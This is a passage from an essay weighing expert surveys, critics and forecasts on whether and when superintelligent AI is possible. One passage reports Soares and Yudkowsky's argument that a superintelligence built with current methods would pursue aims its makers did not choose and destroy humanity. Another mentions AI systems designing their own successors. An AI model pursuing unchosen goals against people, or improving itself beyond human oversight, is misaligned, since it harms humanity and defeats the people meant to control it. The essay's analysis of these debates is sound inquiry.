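Neither group was typical. Two-fifths of the answers to Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire came from the AGI conferences, whose participants were committed to building artificial general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three responded. Those three mostly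 expected human-level machines earlier than their groups did, but three answers are too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away.

### Surveys of thousands

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which put nearly the same questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Assuming that science continued without disruption, the researchers' combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10 per cent chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 50 per cent date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

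This milestone is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, since a typical person is nowhere near the best at every task. But the combined forecast doesn't show how many people think it will never happen. A researcher who believes that can only enter very low probabilities or very distant years, which can't be picked out once the answers are combined.

Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could fully take over all occupations by 2116, 69 years later than the date they gave when asked about tasks. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should also be able to do every job. The different wording produced this gap, perhaps because "occupation" makes people think of trust and responsibility, or of how slowly employers change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented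 weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that AI optimists are more likely to end up in the sample.

About 20,000 researchers received the 2023 invitation, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. Grace and colleagues found mostly similar response rates across the groups they compared. That makes bias by traits like region or seniority less of a concern, but it doesn't show how many people declined because they thought the questions made no sense.

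The sample also leaves out the professions that have produced most of the arguments for impossibility. Penrose is a physicist, Hoel a neuroscientist, van Rooij a cognitive scientist and Smith a philosopher. Invitations go only to authors at the main AI conferences, so none of these four would receive one unless they published there.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked them how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost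 of human labour.

The median answer was 80 per cent, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Medians don't combine exactly, but together these imply a chance of about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent by 2050, and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent by 2065.

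The remaining 20 per cent has to cover wars, bans, slow progress, and disagreement on the panel about whether a system counts as AGI, so it isn't the share of experts who think AGI impossible. Questions about what other people will conclude are also easy to misread. According to the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report after readers found an error in how it handled one such question.

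### Critics of the method

Named critics are easier to classify because they explain their views. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and ran AI research at Meta for years. He thinks large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world behaves or how to plan in it. But he has said repeatedly that machines will one day surpass people in every field where people are intelligent. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a different design, built around a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop world models.

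The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and proposed five tests. One was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and another was to translate ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Robots are still poor at the first, but AI has now written checkable proofs on an unexpectedly large scale. Marcus has also said that he expects AGI eventually, but he disputes the claim that more data and bigger networks will be enough.

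Many AI researchers shared this doubt when the AAAI surveyed them for its 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about only one way of reaching AGI, though people sometimes cite the figure as if three-quarters of researchers had rejected AGI altogether. The survey also predates most of the progress in reasoning models, which combine larger networks with new training methods. It isn't obvious whether these models count as scaling up or as the new idea the critics were asking for.

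Calling a method wrong for reaching a goal normally implies that the goal can be reached, and LeCun is spending investors' money on that assumption. If he or Marcus is right, a lot of today's spending will be wasted and superintelligence will take longer to achieve, but it will still be feasible.

### Critics of the pace and of the word

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Such technologies transform the world, but slowly, because companies have to find uses for them, make them safe where mistakes are dangerous, and reorganise work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades for AI, however quickly the models improve.

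They seem to dispute the timetable, but part of their argument also questions whether superintelligence is possible. They think there are relatively few real tasks at which human limits are severe enough for a machine to far outperform people. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, however intelligent. If the same is true of most fields, a machine could far exceed us in mathematics and still never meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires it to far exceed us in almost every field. Amateurs have out-predicted professional intelligence analysts, which suggests that it is possible to do better than ordinary experts, but not how much better.

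Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Both sides agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed soon, but they disagreed about how likely that was.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions what people mean by intelligence. In a 2024 essay in *Science* on the nature of AGI, she contrasted AI researchers who treat intelligence as something a machine can maximise with scientists of the mind who see it as a set of abilities shaped by a body and its surroundings. On the second view, it isn't clear what it would mean to have far more intelligence. She thinks only long scientific study of intelligence can settle the matter. This leaves the possibility of superintelligence open, since someone who finds a claim too vague to assess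 could still accept a more precise version of it.

Other critics think that AI is barely useful at all. The newsletter *Understanding AI* places them at the opposite end of the spectrum from Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat talk of thinking machines mainly as a way of selling products. Their claim is about present systems and the people who market them, so even if it were entirely correct, it would not settle whether someone could build superintelligence in fifty years.

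### Critics who want to stop it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would have aims its makers didn't choose and would destroy humanity in pursuing them. Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to agree to halt the work. They don't claim to know when someone will succeed, but they have no doubt that someone could, and their case for a treaty depends on that possibility.

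The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun. The three disagree about the danger and the best method, but all expect machines to surpass people. Some signatories may not share that expectation. A person who gives superintelligence only a 5 per cent chance might still want to ban it, since a small chance of disaster can be enough reason.

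Concern has since spread inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing that automated research. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic over the rush towards superintelligence. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

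In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) finds it plausible that AI systems could now design better successors, and asks whether anyone should let them. He analyses the decision as a game between two parties who each choose whether to start, an analysis that would be unnecessary if he considered such systems impossible.

### The people who say it can't be done

The best-known published arguments for impossibility come from about a dozen people, and they don't all deny the same thing:

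- Van Rooij, Guest and four co-authors deny that anyone could produce human-level AI by machine learning in a realistic time. They accept that it is physically possible.
- Lucas argued that no machine of the kind Gödel's theorem covers can equal the human mind. Penrose agrees about ordinary computers but doesn't rule out other physical devices.
- Landgrebe and Smith deny that any computer could ever have general intelligence. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland reached the same conclusion in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020), reviving Dreyfus's argument that computers don't live in the world as people do.
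- Hoel expects machines to equal people but denies that they could become truly superintelligent.

Only Hoel's argument, if it worked, would rule out a superintelligence of every design. The others leave some route open, at least in principle, through a different method or a different kind of machine.

A larger group doubts that superintelligence is achievable but does not deny the possibility. Kelly gives a singularity some chance, and Thorstad disputes explosive growth rather than human-level machines. The philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote in 2016 that true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible". Winikoff (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Otago, argued that we know human-level intelligence is possible because we have it, but we do not know whether superintelligence is possible. He compared intelligence to a falling body, which speeds up only until air resistance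 balances its weight.

Winikoff also wrote that people with relevant expertise were generally sceptical of the possibility. His evidence was a survey about the speed of progress, in which researchers found explosive progress after human-level AI "possible but improbable". Müller and Bostrom's respondents also thought such fast progress unlikely. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines, but a 75 per cent chance within thirty.

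Few prominent critics who have published an argument seem to deny that superintelligence is possible, though nobody has counted the researchers who privately deny it. It is less accurate to say that critics dispute only timing or precautions. LeCun and Marcus also raise objections about method, Mitchell raises objections about meaning, and Narayanan and Kapoor question how far machines could surpass humans at all.

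### How the dates have fared

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions, but most recent ones have underestimated it. In October 2026 Todd scored predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Reading the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have produced fairly accurate forecasts.

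Two of Todd's own forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's guess. The best score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23 per cent by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, but AI had already passed 50 per cent by the end of 2025.

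AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Each of the seven carries a million-dollar prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel later gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help, by 2040. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026 with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

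The same forecasters were much more accurate about the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. They underestimated what models can do in tests but were about right on how slowly those abilities change everything else, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

Several famous forecasts about AI have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve loud public predictions and had settled five by August 2026. One came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four failures include Hinton's claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The loudest predictions tend to be bold, so the list doesn't measure how well experts forecast in general.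 Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also contrasts company leaders with other experts. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The first of those years is nearly over, and models still fail at much ordinary office work.

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would sooner lay off all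 its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the dates.

After METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4 per cent. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

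These dates rest heavily on METR's report, and most of the report's key evidence is secret. The group's methods also give different dates for the automated researcher. Extrapolating from staff estimates of how much more productive AI makes them gives mid-2028, while the group's main model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure, gives February 2027. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also want companies to pause, so the people with some of the earliest dates are among the strongest critics of building superintelligence now.

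*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that other experts also say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. But serious forecasters differ by more than two decades. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, answering about half a year earlier, gave a median of 2050 for a milestone that is easier in some respects.

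### What a missed date tells us

When progress beats a forecast, the forecaster has most reason to change the date. How much it should change anyone's view of what is possible depends on what they think might stand in the way. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent belief that some barrier rules out superintelligence, 50 per cent that it is feasible but far off, and 30 per cent that it is feasible and near. AI then solves dozens of famous mathematical problems. They judge that this had a 10 per cent chance of happening if there is a barrier, 5 per cent if superintelligence is far off and 40 per cent if it is near. Multiplying each belief by its chance and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent gives:

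| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the results | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier rules it out | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| Feasible but far off | 50% | 5% | 15% |
| Feasible and near | 30% | 40% | 73% |

Belief that superintelligence is near more than doubles, while belief that it is feasible rises only from 80 to 88 per cent. If the person had expected a barrier to appear only after machines had mastered mathematics, the figure in the second column might be 20 per cent instead of 10. Belief that superintelligence is feasible would then fall to about 78 per cent, while belief that it is near would still rise, to 65 per cent.

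Fast progress therefore counts most against critics who said that machines would fail early, as Landgrebe and Smith did. It counts much less against Lerchner's abstraction barrier, which machines would meet only after mastering human concepts. Similarly, Musk's failed prediction of a machine by 2025 is evidence that his date was wrong, but it doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

### What expert agreement is worth

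The people who know most about AI systems often have a stake in them. Company employees may own shares whose price depends on high expectations for AI. Critics have interests too. The success of LeCun's company depends on language models being a dead end, or at least a detour, and a well-known sceptic would lose face by changing sides. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in a University College London survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. We can't tell from this whether the belief led to the enthusiasm or the other way round.

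People's opinions deserve more weight when they speak against their own interests. The 1,386 employees were asking for the means to slow down the work that pays them. Advertising doesn't easily explain why a researcher would give up the job, even if calling a product dangerously powerful helps sell it. Still, their statements are better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right.

Agreement also counts for less when people rely on the same evidence. If 2,778 researchers have read the same papers and watched the same scores rise, their answers are not 2,778 independent observations. Lifland and colleagues moved their date after reading a single METR report, and anyone else who moved theirs because of that report would add little independent support.

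Experts have predicted AI progress poorly. Simon expected machines to do any human work by 1985, while AI authors surveyed in a 2024 paper were almost three decades too late in a forecast about mathematics. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to fall around "in 25 years or so", regardless of when they are made. Since that interval has stayed the same for half a century, the predictions can't be based on much evidence about the date.

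These errors are mainly about dates, and expertise may help even less in judging what is possible. AI researchers know how to train networks and what current ones get wrong. But whether any physical system could far outthink people also depends on neuroscience, physics and the theory of computation, and most survey respondents are laypeople in those fields. Their broad agreement is useful mainly as a check, because if there were a simple, decisive proof that human-level machines were impossible, thousands of technically trained people would probably have noticed it. Someone like LeCun, who has readily told colleagues that their method is hopeless, would have had good reason to use it.
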